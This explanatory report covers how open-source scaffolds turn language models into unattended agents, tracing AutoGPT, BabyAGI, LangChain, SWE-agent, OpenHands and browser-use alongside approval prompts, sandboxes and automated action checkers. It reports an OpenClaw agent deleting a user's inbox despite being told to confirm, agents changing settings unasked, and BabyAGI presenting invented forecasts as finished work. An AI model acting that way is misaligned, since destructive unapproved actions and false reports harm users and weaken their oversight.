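# How open-source scaffolds turn language models into unattended agents, and what a ban on autonomy could reach

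## What turns a language model into an unattended agent

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that takes in text and produces more. An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The agent runs unattended when no person approves or watches each action. Two open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, made the idea famous in 2023. By 2026, people were leaving successors to these programs running overnight.

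Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) is a first-hand account by one of the company's machine-learning researchers of leaving an agent to work overnight. The researcher had installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small separate computer because putting it on a work laptop seemed unwise. At midnight the researcher was still typing in tasks when the agent replied, "Go to sleep - I'll have everything ready by morning." The next morning, a message from the agent listed what it had done, where it was stuck and what it needed from the researcher.

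The same account gives other examples of such work. After the researcher plugged in a new drive, the agent found it, mounted it and set the computer to load it at every start, a step nobody had explicitly requested. When told that its owner wanted to spend less on transcribing voice messages, the agent wrote a small transcription program, tested it and changed its own settings to use it. It also kept notes about its owner in text files and updated them without prompting.

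### From text to action

A language model can do none of this alone. It continues text, and *How coding agents work* (Willison) gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Larger models continue longer and harder texts, including computer programs, in the same way. Models read and write in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that this includes the model's output.

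The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember because ordinary software stores the conversation and sends all of it to the model again each time the user adds a message.

The software around the model is called a scaffold, harness or wrapper. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), based on the source code of eleven coding agents, treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reserves "harness" for the part that keeps the agent going and "scaffold" for the extra tools and memory. The difference matters little, so "scaffold" here means all of this software.

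A scaffold uses tools to turn a model's text into action. The scaffold runs the tools, and "the model never runs anything", as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* puts it. A tool is a function that the scaffold makes available to the model, such as the weather lookup in Willison's example. The scaffold adds an instruction to the model's input saying that, to get the weather, it should end its reply with the tool's name and a city, in a fixed format. If the model produces text in that format, the scaffold finds it, probably by simple pattern matching, and calls the weather service. It then adds the answer to the conversation and calls the model again.

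A weather lookup is harmless, but most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful tools execute code. With a tool that runs terminal commands, a model can do whatever a person could do by typing commands on the same machine, unless the scaffold restricts it.

The agent loop repeats a single step, in which the scaffold calls the model, carries out the action the model names and returns the result. If an action fails, the agent receives the error message and can try something else. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without a loop as an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reduces the scaffold to four elements: a loop, tools, context management and some form of control over what the agent does. All six systems it examined had all four elements, though the paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this.

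### One step, from prompt to result

Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, gives a worked example from Codex, the company's coding agent. The user types a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The scaffold builds the model's prompt by placing several things before that request: general instructions, a list of the available tools with the format each one expects, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, and a note of the current folder.

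Before producing a diagram, the model replies with a request to use the shell tool, which runs terminal commands. The requested command is "cat README.md", which prints the file's contents on most computers. The request is only structured text with a name, a command and an identifying number, so nothing has happened outside the model yet.

The scaffold checks the request against its permission settings. If the settings require approval, the scaffold pauses and shows the command to a person, who allows or refuses it. Otherwise it runs the command. The computer returns the text of the README, and the scaffold adds it to the end of the history with the same identifying number as the request.

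The scaffold then calls the model again with the old prompt unchanged, followed by the tool request and its result. The prompt now includes the README, so the model can produce the next command, perhaps one that edits the file. This repeats until the model's reply contains no tool request, only a message such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The scaffold treats that message as the signal to stop. The user sees the message, but the main product of the run is the changed file.

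A single request can lead to hundreds of these steps, and the history grows with every one. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop, common to Codex, OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in which the scaffold checks the size of the history after each tool result. If the history has passed a set size, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version before calling the model again. The run can then continue, but the model no longer has access to anything the shorter version leaves out.

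This is one reason to distinguish an approval prompt from an instruction to ask. An approval prompt is part of the scaffold's code, so the command waits for an answer whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction to ask is only text in the history. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to pause for confirmation before acting, but it deleted Yue's entire inbox anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. The set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the real one, the agent lost the original instruction, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. An approval prompt in the scaffold would have held the first deletion until Yue answered.

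Something also has to start the run. In Bolin's example, a person does this by typing. OpenClaw adds a timer, so nobody has to be present when a run starts or while it continues. The Hugging Face researcher's agent used the timer to send a briefing every morning and reminders about work twice a week. An agent can also schedule its own runs. The Decoder describes an operator who told an OpenClaw agent to set up scheduled jobs that would check GitHub, the code-sharing site, for mentions of the agent and look for projects there.

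### Acting, acting without approval, and succeeding

People discussing "autonomous AI" tend to conflate three separate properties: whether an agent can act, whether it is allowed to act without asking, and whether it will finish the job.

An agent's capacity to act depends on its tools and on what those tools can reach. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call this capacity agency and separate it from autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that does sums in the background all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little agency. If an agent has a browser, a terminal and a document editor but checks with its user before continuing, it has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

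Software makers build the same separation into their products. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes two controls, a sandbox mode and an approval policy. The sandbox mode limits what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. A user can loosen either one without changing the other. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

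Somebody chooses whether to let an agent act without asking. Feng and colleagues show this by describing five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and request (to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI). In the most restricted version, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. Further up the scale, the agent draws up the plan and consults the user along the way. At the top, the user only observes.

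Companies already make this choice for their own agents. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an ExxonMobil scheme that grades each agent separately on what it can do and what the company authorises it to do. They compare this to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs approval. The authorised level can't exceed the agent's capability, and the company may set it lower depending on the risk and on whether people can undo a mistake. They regard a coding agent's change to a shared code repository as reversible, but not commands to an industrial chemical process.

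That ceiling is company policy, though, not a technical limit. Anyone can switch off the approval prompts on a weak model as easily as on a strong one. Feng and colleagues accept that an agent with limited capabilities can work alone if the task is simple and well defined.

Usage data also suggest that how much autonomy users give an agent depends on more than the model's capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with every action automatically approved in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. Anthropic lists growing trust and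 more ambitious tasks among the likely causes. The data come from a single product whose user base was changing quickly.

An agent is "unattended" when it is permitted to act without a person approving or watching each action. The term doesn't describe how much the agent can reach or how good its work will be. Switching off approval prompts doesn't necessarily make a run unattended, because the user may still be at the screen. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code in around 9% of turns (a turn is all the work that follows one user message), compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had switched from approving actions to watching them.

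A run checked only by software is still unattended, though it may well be safer than a run with no checks. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing Claude Code's approval prompts, by default on several subscription plans, with a second program that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the agent returns to asking a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Until then, it can keep working while the user is asleep.

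Tools and permission alone do not make a model succeed at long tasks. Reid and colleagues call the scaffold "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent, because much of the ability to plan and use tools comes from how developers train the model. They also distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, which is succeeding consistently at the same kind of task. The Hugging Face researcher, though impressed by OpenClaw, once found it stuck in a loop over a faulty script and had to tell it to take notes on what it had already tried. It might have stayed in the loop if nobody had been watching.

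The time horizon, the usual measure of success on long tasks, is based on how long a task would take a human. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. That figure doesn't measure how long the model runs or whether anyone is watching it.

Feng and colleagues mention that some researchers have argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Critics of such a ban say it would target nothing scarce, because anyone can write the loop, which Willison estimates takes a few dozen lines of code in its simplest form. Others reply that rules can still bind products and the firms that sell them, or that the scarce part is a model reliable enough to run unattended.

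## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: how the 2023 agents worked and why they failed

AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared within a week of each other in spring 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each consisted of a loop around GPT-4, so they were an early test of whether a loop is enough to turn an existing model into an unattended agent.

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, posted a prototype called Task-Driven Autonomous Agent on Twitter on 28 March 2023. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces it to people who were using ChatGPT as a start-up co-founder to produce business ideas and marketing material. Nakajima wanted to automate the whole process and have GPT-4 run a company by itself. A friend who saw the post called the result BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence. Nakajima realised only then that the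 program would work better on tasks in general.

Nakajima based BabyAGI's design on his own working day. In *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, a Fast Company article from that April, he described starting each morning with the first item on a list, adding tasks during the day and reordering the list at night. BabyAGI follows the same steps. Nakajima cut the prototype to 140 lines, 105 of them working code, and published the code for others to build on.

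Toran Bruce Richards, who runs the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, had released AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) on 30 March. He originally wanted an agent to email him daily news about AI. According to Fast Company, he found that existing models struggled to plan long-term and could not refine their approach in response to feedback, so he built AutoGPT to add both abilities from outside the model. In his announcement, which Soter reproduces, he presented it as an experiment in making GPT-4 fully autonomous.

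Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out in April 2023 that neither project involved training a model. Both repeatedly called existing models through the providers' interfaces. They still drew a large response. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reports that AutoGPT reached 100,000 stars on GitHub on 21 April, when BabyAGI had 12,000. Stars are bookmarks, so these figures measure interest rather than use.

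### BabyAGI's cycle

BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks and works through it. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program with the LangChain software library, contains the full code. In outline:

```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]
repeat:
    task   = take the first item off tasks
    past   = names of up to 5 finished tasks
    result = model(objective, past, task)          # execute
    save result in the database                    # store
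    tasks += model(objective, task, result, tasks) # create
    tasks  = model(objective, tasks)               # reorder
```

Each pass makes three calls to a model, each with a different prompt. The first prompt contains the objective and one task, and the program saves the model's response in a database. The second contains that response and the tasks still waiting, with instructions to create new tasks that don't overlap with them. The third contains instructions to put the whole list in order without removing anything. The three prompts, which people described as separate "agents", are templates of a few sentences each.

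The program has no test for whether it has met the objective, and no equivalent of the final message that ends a Codex run. LangChain's version runs forever unless the user sets a maximum number of passes.

BabyAGI also could do little while it ran, because its "execute" step only returned text, and no part of the original program acted on that text. Its only effects were charges to its owner's OpenAI account and entries in its own database. Kahn reports that Nakajima's version did not carry out its responses, and LangChain describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks". In Feng and colleagues' terms, it had plenty of autonomy but almost no agency. Other developers, including LangChain's team, soon wrote versions that could act on the internet.

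LangChain's sample run is an example of this pretending. The objective was a weather report for San Francisco that day, with a limit of three passes. On the first pass, the model wrote a to-do list. On the second, it wrote that it had gathered the forecast, a low of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and a high of 68. On the third, it wrote that skies were clear and the expected range was 60 to 70 degrees. The program had no connection to any weather service, so the model had made up all of these numbers.

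The two ranges also disagree because the program retrieves only the names of finished tasks, not their results, when it looks up past work to include in the "execute" prompt. On the third pass, the prompt therefore included the name of the finished task, "gather data on the expected temperature range", but not the range itself.

Meanwhile, the list grew from five tasks after the first pass to nine after the second, and publication of the report slipped from fifth place to ninth. Despite the instruction to avoid overlap, the longer list had one task to determine the probability of precipitation and another to collect data on expected precipitation. In this run each finished task created more work than it removed, though three passes are too few to judge the program by.

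### AutoGPT's cycle

AutoGPT could act, and it was far larger than BabyAGI, at about 7,300 lines by Latent Space's count. The user gives the agent a name, a role and some goals, and the scaffold builds a prompt around them. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* reproduces part of the code, which combines numbered lists of constraints and available commands with a description of the format the model must reply in.

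That format has fields for the model's thoughts, reasoning, plan and self-criticism, followed by one command with its arguments. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) gives a complete step from an agent whose job was to build websites with Vue, a web-programming framework. In its thoughts, the model proposed checking for a new version of Vue before starting on a to-do list website. Its reasoning was that the latest version would have bug fixes. Its plan had three items, and its self-criticism was "None". The command was a Google search for the latest Vue update.

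Only the command has any effect outside the model, and the other fields are there to improve the choice of command. Latent Space relates this to earlier discoveries about prompting. In 2022, researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt raised GPT-3's test scores, and a method called ReAct combined such reasoning with the choice of a tool. In a June overview of such agents, Weng (2023) counts self-criticism as part of planning, as a way for an agent to learn from its mistakes. But the scaffold could only require the model to fill in the criticism field, not ensure that the criticism was good.

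The rest of the step works as it does in Codex. The commands let AutoGPT search the web, read and write files, generate images, send tweets and start other agents. From 1 April, two days after the release, it could also write and run Python programs. Richards wrote in a post about the update, quoted by Gizmodo, that this would let AutoGPT "recursively debug, develop and self-improve".

The remaining part was memory. The version of GPT-4 in Xiao's calculations had a context window of 8,000 tokens, which a long run would quickly overflow. AutoGPT therefore saved earlier steps outside the model as vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. Before each call, the scaffold turned the current situation into a vector, found the closest saved vectors and added their text to the prompt.

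Software called a vector database does this search quickly over millions of entries, and AutoGPT could use one called Pinecone. Xiao thought this was overkill. An agent rarely accumulated 10,000 memories, and comparing a vector of 256 numbers with each of 10,000 others takes about 2.6 million multiplications, which a computer finishes in under a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. The developers seem to have reached a similar view, because a later README for *Auto-GPT* makes an ordinary local file the default and Pinecone an option.

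The project listed "long-term memory" as a feature, but according to the same README, the program wiped that memory at the start of every run unless the user had chosen a database called Redis and changed a setting to keep its contents.

### Continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT stopped after every step and waited for a person. In an early README for *Auto-GPT*, the user types "NEXT COMMAND" to authorise the agent to continue, or "exit" to quit. The developers soon shortened these commands. In the later README, "y" approves one command, "y -N" approves the next N commands, and "n" ends the program. The user can also type feedback for the model.

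Starting AutoGPT with the "--continuous" option removed the approval prompt. The early README already describes this as running the AI "without user authorisation, 100% automated". The developers advised against it, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise". Users could stop it by pressing Ctrl+C. In the later README, the developers also recommended running AutoGPT on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one, for tasks that needed high security.

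The early README is undated, but Xiao's example of 13 April already has the newer "y -N" prompt, so the older instructions must come from the first two weeks. Users could therefore let the agent run unattended with a documented switch almost from the beginning, and nobody had to solve a technical problem to provide it. Latent Space distinguished a continuous mode limited to a set number of steps from an unlimited one. It described both as fully autonomous but "very likely to go wrong" and said users had to monitor them closely, so anyone who followed that advice gave up the approval prompt without gaining any free time.

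### How the agents failed

Many users who left AutoGPT to run on its own came back to find no results. Xiao cites several tweets about agents that were still stuck in a loop after a whole night. Those runs were fully unattended, presumably in continuous mode.

Other agents strayed from their goals. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, told Fast Company about an agent that was supposed to research the market for waterproof shoes and drifted into researching shoelaces. "They get confused," Omar said, adding that the agents could not tell when they were repeating themselves.

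Xiao blamed many of the failures on the way GPT-4 divided up a problem. A person dividing a job knows roughly when a part is small enough to do directly, and notices when two parts require the same work. GPT-4 often failed at both, so an agent might solve the same subproblem several times. The two overlapping precipitation tasks in LangChain's weather run are a small example.

Mistakes also built up because the loop returned the model's own output to it as input. BabyAGI's invented forecast went into the next prompt as the result of a completed task, with nothing to mark it as false. AutoGPT was better off because web searches and Python errors brought in outside information, but the model still wrote its plans and summaries. Latent Space quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as writing that models are "completely unaware of their own strengths and limitations", including their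 limited context windows, and that one unlucky output can send them off the rails. Someone chatting with a model can correct such an output, but in continuous mode the next step builds on it.

Even when AutoGPT completed a task, it could not save the steps as a function and run them again with one word changed. Xiao estimated that a small task, such as finding a Christmas recipe, would cost $14.40, and that finding a Thanksgiving recipe would cost the same again. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up large bills.

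This evidence consists of tweets, a few developers' experiences and an opinion article, and nobody reported success rates. Failures may also have attracted more attention than quiet successes. Still, the accounts are consistent with one another and with METR's later estimate that GPT-4's 50% time horizon was only a few minutes. AutoGPT's developers warned in the early README that it might not do well in complex, real-world business scenarios, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results.

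### Tools, memory or the model

Observers in 2023 had three main explanations: the agents had too few tools, too little memory, or a model that wasn't good enough.

BabyAGI had no tools, which explains much of its failure. AutoGPT, however, probably would have failed even with a longer list of commands. Xiao argued that its short list limited the tasks it could do, but the list included running Python, and an agent that can run its own programs can build many of the tools it lacks. Codex, for example, does much of its work through a single shell tool. AutoGPT's tools may have been poor in other ways, such as how clearly they reported errors.

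Memory is a more plausible cause. An agent whose prompt contains no record of a failed attempt may repeat it, which is the behaviour Omar described. Similarity search is a poor substitute for a complete history because it finds passages on related subjects, while an agent in a loop needs an ordered list of what it has already tried. But better memory hasn't eliminated the problem. The Hugging Face researcher's agent kept notes in files and still got stuck in a loop.

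Latent Space attributed more of the failure to the model. It cited *Sparks of AGI*, an early study of GPT-4 that called planning a notable weakness, and concluded that agents would probably not be reliable until the underlying models improved. Richards had noticed the same weakness but had bet that a scaffold could make up for it. AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 for a plan at every step, but the plans it got weren't good enough to complete a long task.

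Since 2025, researchers explaining why models have improved have increasingly pointed to a change in how developers train them, rather than just their size. Learning to continue text teaches a model what a plan looks like, but gives it little practice in carrying out its own plan and recovering when a step fails. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, this training doesn't need a person to mark each attempt.

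In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called this kind of training the major new stage of that year. He wrote that models trained this way "learn to break down problem solving into intermediate calculations" and pick up strategies for going back and forth until they solve a problem. Breaking down problems and backing out of dead ends were among the things the 2023 agents did worst. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* dates the breakthrough to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model showing that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning-like behaviour.

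Working through fifty commands differs from solving a mathematics puzzle in one long reply, though. Brown, then a researcher at the bank Morgan Stanley, connected the two in the talk *What RL Means for Agents* (2025) by treating an agent's attempts at a task as training material. In another talk, *Training Agentic Reasoners* (2025), Brown argued that reliable tool use requires not only a good agent loop but also environments in which a model can practise and rewards for the behaviour the application needs.

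*Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* reports that Amazon researchers raised agents' success rates on tasks that take many turns by training them in simulated environments with checkable outcomes. This worked even with small models and little training data, which suggests that model size is not the whole explanation.

None of these sources reports a rerun of the 2023 AutoGPT with a newer model, which would be the most direct test. Context windows, tools and scaffolds improved over the same years, so the change in training can't explain all of the improvement. But the basic loop has hardly changed. Since it failed with GPT-4 and does useful work with later models, the model was probably the main obstacle, and training on multi-step problems is the best available explanation for why later models do better.

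That also helps to explain why forecasts made in 2023 were wrong in both directions. Enthusiasts expected agents to be useful immediately, and Kahn suggested that the free programs could threaten start-ups such as Adept AI, which had raised $415 million to build assistants. Latent Space compared the agents to self-driving cars as they were in about 2015 and predicted that people would hand over control gradually during the next decade. Within three years, people were leaving agents to work overnight.

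### What became of the two projects

By then both projects had changed direction. Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in October 2023 and turned AutoGPT into a platform on which users build their own automated workflows. One example workflow in the AutoGPT repository transcribes each new video on a YouTube channel, picks out the best quotations and publishes a post about them. The steps are set before the run begins, which avoids two of the original program's worst problems, that the model had to invent a plan and that the user had to pay for it to do so again on each run.

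The new platform is also less open than the old agent. Its code is under the Polyform Shield licence, which forbids using it to compete with its owner, while the rest of the repository keeps the permissive MIT licence. The project has kept its following. Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists 178,271 stars.

BabyAGI grew to about 800 lines within weeks as people added features, but Nakajima eventually decided that expanding it was the wrong approach. In September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, he archived the original and replaced it with a different program under the same name, which he says is not meant for production use. The new BabyAGI is an experimental framework for an agent that builds itself. It stores functions in a database, tracks how they depend on each other, and loads them when needed. Nakajima reasons that the best way to make a general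 agent is to make "the simplest thing that can build itself".

The original AutoGPT agent is still available under the label "classic". According to its current documentation, the agent can access only files in its own folder by default, and users can set a continuous run to end after a chosen number of steps. The switch for continuous mode remains, with almost the same warning as in 2023.

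## Open agent frameworks from LangChain to OpenHands and browser-use

AutoGPT and BabyAGI were finished programs, each built around one loop. Other developers published frameworks, which supply ready-made parts for building agents. The main open projects each added something to the basic loop: interchangeable tools, conversations between agents, commands designed for a model, an isolated computer to work on, or a way to read web pages. Anyone may use, change and sell the code under the projects' licences, which are Apache 2.0 for Hugging Face's smolagents and MIT for the others described here.

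Some of these additions made up for weaknesses in the models of the time, and better models have since made several unnecessary. The ones that have lasted mostly connect an agent to the outside world or limit the damage it can do there.

### LangChain and interchangeable parts

The programmer Harrison Chase released LangChain in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Its name refers to chains, fixed sequences of steps where the output of one model call can go into the next prompt. A developer could take a prompt template, a model and a tool such as web search from the library and join them in a few lines of code. The developer could then switch to another company's model by replacing one part.

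A LangChain agent lets the model choose the order of steps, whereas in a chain the developer sets it in advance. LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, written in the weeks after AutoGPT appeared, uses "agent" to mean only the model. Separate code, the AgentExecutor, ran the model in a loop until it met a stopping condition. This design made the ReAct method, in which the model reasons before choosing a tool, reusable.

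LangChain's developers rebuilt parts of AutoGPT and BabyAGI within weeks of their release. They copied the two programs' prompt templates and loops and connected them to the models, tools and vector databases that LangChain already supported. So even in 2023, the famous agents were little more than a standard loop with different prompts.

One real difference between AutoGPT and LangChain's own agents was memory. LangChain's agents sent the model the full list of earlier steps at every call. LangChain's developers considered this unworkable for runs as long as AutoGPT's, so they adopted AutoGPT's method of searching for similar past steps. Context windows are now large enough that Codex normally sends the full history, so similarity search is largely unnecessary for the steps of a single run.

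The developers had also noticed that their agents sometimes strayed from the objective after a few steps. They thought BabyAGI's task list might help by tracking progress, though they described their evidence as anecdotal.

LangGraph, which the same company released in January 2024, gives the developer more control over the order of steps. The developer lays out the agent as a graph, in which each node is a model call or ordinary code and each connection sets what may come next. A connection back to an earlier node makes a loop. LangGraph can save the state of a run as it goes, so a program can pause for a person's approval and continue hours later, or recover after a crash.

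In October 2025 the company LangChain released version 1.0 of LangGraph and of its older library, also called LangChain, whose standard agent now runs on LangGraph. A 2026 guide to agent frameworks on the blog of Browser Use, the company behind browser-use, lists LangGraph as one of its six choices.

### Conversations between agents

Microsoft researchers released AutoGen in 2023, and João Moura released CrewAI around the end of that year. Both let a developer divide a job among several agents. In AutoGen, the agents send each other messages. One might write a program while another runs it and replies with the errors. In CrewAI, the developer gives each agent a role and a goal, then assigns tasks to the "crew" in a fixed order or through a manager agent.

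Each of these agents still runs the ordinary loop. A message from another agent reaches the model as text in its prompt, like a tool result. Splitting the job lets each agent have its own history and tools. A research agent can read twenty web pages and pass on one paragraph, so the pages don't fill the writing agent's context window. A developer can also give one agent access to the terminal and another access to the email account.

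The drawback is that the second agent has only the paragraph, so it can't tell whether the first agent made something up. Similarly, BabyAGI's later prompts presented an invented weather forecast as finished work.

LangChain distinguished two ways of connecting agents. In one, an agent stays in charge, calling another as a tool and waiting for its answer. In the other, which LangChain took from the research project CAMEL, two agents talk as equals. In 2023, LangChain was already describing agents that used other agents as tools, although *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) credits a later project, OpenHands, with pioneering delegation to specialist agents.

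A framework can run several agents and still keep a person involved. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares twelve frameworks and lists AutoGen as one of only four that let a person interrupt a run or add instructions partway through. That count seems too strict because it leaves out AutoGPT, which accepted typed feedback at each approval prompt.

In October 2025 Microsoft introduced Agent Framework, a successor to AutoGen, and limited AutoGen to maintenance. CrewAI became a company that sells a hosted platform alongside the free library, and it also appears in Browser Use's 2026 guide.

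### Commands designed for a model

SWE-agent, which Princeton researchers released in spring 2024, fixes bugs in software. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) noted in *SWE-agent* that programmers rarely do complex work in a bare terminal and instead use editors that show where they are in a file and point out mistakes. A model working through the Linux shell, a text terminal, had no such help. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning if an edit breaks the program. The researchers therefore designed an "agent-computer interface", a set of commands and responses meant for a model.

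In one example, a model using SWE-agent changes a condition in a file of 3,093 lines. SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time, along with how many lines lie above and below. The model replies with "edit 404:407" and the replacement text. The scaffold then runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors such as wrong indentation. If the edit introduced a serious error, the scaffold discards it, shows the model what went wrong and prompts it to try again. Otherwise, it makes the change and displays the new version.

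The interface also controls how much text the model receives. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the model gets none of them, only a suggestion to write a more specific query. If a command prints nothing, the scaffold reports that the command ran successfully. The scaffold shortens every result except the last five to a single line.

The researchers tested SWE-agent on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems reported in real Python projects, where a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of them. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that retrieved relevant files and had a model write the fix in one go, so the comparison mostly shows the value of using a loop at all.

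To test the interface itself, the paper compared two agents using the same model on a subset of 300 problems. SWE-agent solved 18.0%, and an agent with only the plain shell solved 11.0%. The paper's introduction gives a gap of 10.7 percentage points, but that figure matches a comparison with a shell agent whose prompt lacked a worked demonstration, so seven points is the fairer estimate.

Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time:

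| Version of SWE-agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete interface | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the error check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| No demonstration in the prompt | 16.3% |

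An interface that suits people can make a model perform worse. Agents that were shown search matches one at a time, as in editors made for people, did worse than agents with no special search commands. They tended to go through every match in turn, which could use up their budget or their context window.

A difference of three points is only nine problems out of 300, so the smaller effects could partly be chance. The edit command made a difference of 23 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

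The interface did less for the quality of the fixes. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, sort the failed runs by cause, and its labels agreed with their own on 87% of a sample. Wrong or overly narrow fixes made up 52% of the failures, and series of failed edits made up 23%. Better commands can reduce the failed edits, but a wrong fix comes from the model's understanding of the problem.

More than half of the runs on the full test still had at least one edit that the linter rejected. Any attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

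The same group later built mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special commands altogether, and has moved most of its work there.

### A container, a record and code as the action

OpenHands began in 2024 as OpenDevin, an open project inspired by Devin, a commercial AI software engineer from the company Cognition. By the time of Wang and colleagues' paper, more than 188 people at universities and companies had contributed. Three of the paper's authors also worked for All Hands AI, the company behind the project.

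For each session, OpenHands starts a Docker container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs, and runs all of the agent's actions there. A small server inside the container receives each action and passes it to a terminal, a Python session or a Chromium browser, then returns the result. The user chooses a folder to make available inside the container, and the rest of the user's files stay outside.

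The container limits the damage a bad command can do to the user's machine. It can't protect the shared folder, because the agent is there to change it. It also can't undo anything the agent does on a website, because the browser inside the container reaches the real internet.

OpenHands also keeps a chronological list of every action, result and user message, which Wang and colleagues call an event stream. The agent's central function turns this list into a prompt, calls the model and converts the reply into a terminal command, Python code, a browser action, a message to the user or a signal to finish. The list therefore gives the model its history and people a log of the run. In the interface, a user can follow the commands and the browser as the agent works and step in with feedback.

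The third addition was code as the main form of action, an approach some of the same researchers had introduced as CodeAct. An agent with fixed tools can do only what those tools allow, usually one call at a time. To find which of fifty files mentions a certain function, an agent with only a file-reading tool might need fifty steps. An agent that can run Python can search all fifty in one step by writing a short loop.

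OpenHands still came with a library of extra functions, but the developers required each one to do something the model couldn't readily write for itself or to call another model, for instance to transcribe speech. They saw no point in wrapping a common Python package that the model already knew how to use. The library did include file-editing functions, which came partly from SWE-agent, so in 2024 the developers still thought models needed help with editing files.

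In December 2024, Hugging Face released smolagents, a small general-purpose library based on the same idea. Its standard agent writes each action as Python code. That code can call tools as functions, and its printed output goes back to the model. One action can therefore call a search tool, filter the results and pass them to a second tool without another model call. Running model-written code on one's own computer is risky, so developers can have smolagents run it in a container instead.

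### A web page as a numbered list

OpenHands gave agents a browser, but web pages are hard for a model to work with. A page's code is long, and most of it concerns layout or parts that a visitor can't see. Magnus Müller and Gregor Zunic released the first version of browser-use in November 2024 to make pages easier for models to use.

A Google search is a small example. The task is to search for pictures of cats, and the browser has opened Google's home page. Browser-use runs a script inside the page that goes through its elements, such as buttons, links and text boxes. The script checks which ones are visible and whether a user could click them or type in them, and numbers those that pass. *DOM Representation*, a machine-written guide to the code, gives a simplified version of the list that the model receives:

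```
[5]<input aria-label='Search'>
[6]<button>Google Search</button>
[7]<a>Images</a>
```

According to code from an earlier version of Browser Use's library, the rest of the prompt includes the task, the previous actions, the open tabs, the date and the number of steps left. It also includes how much of the page lies above and below the visible part, so the model can tell whether to scroll. The scaffold normally attaches a screenshot, and by default it cuts the list off at 40,000 characters.

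In the guide's example, the model replies with a short note ("On Google homepage, need to search for cats"), its next goal and one action:

```
{"input_text": {"index": 5, "text": "cute cats"}}
```

The model only has to give the number 5. The scaffold looks it up in a table it made along with the list, finds the search box and types the words there. Sweeting explains in *Closer to the Metal* that by 2025 each entry held several ways of finding the element again, including its position and the part of the browser responsible for it, because pages keep changing while an agent works and a single reference could easily stop working.

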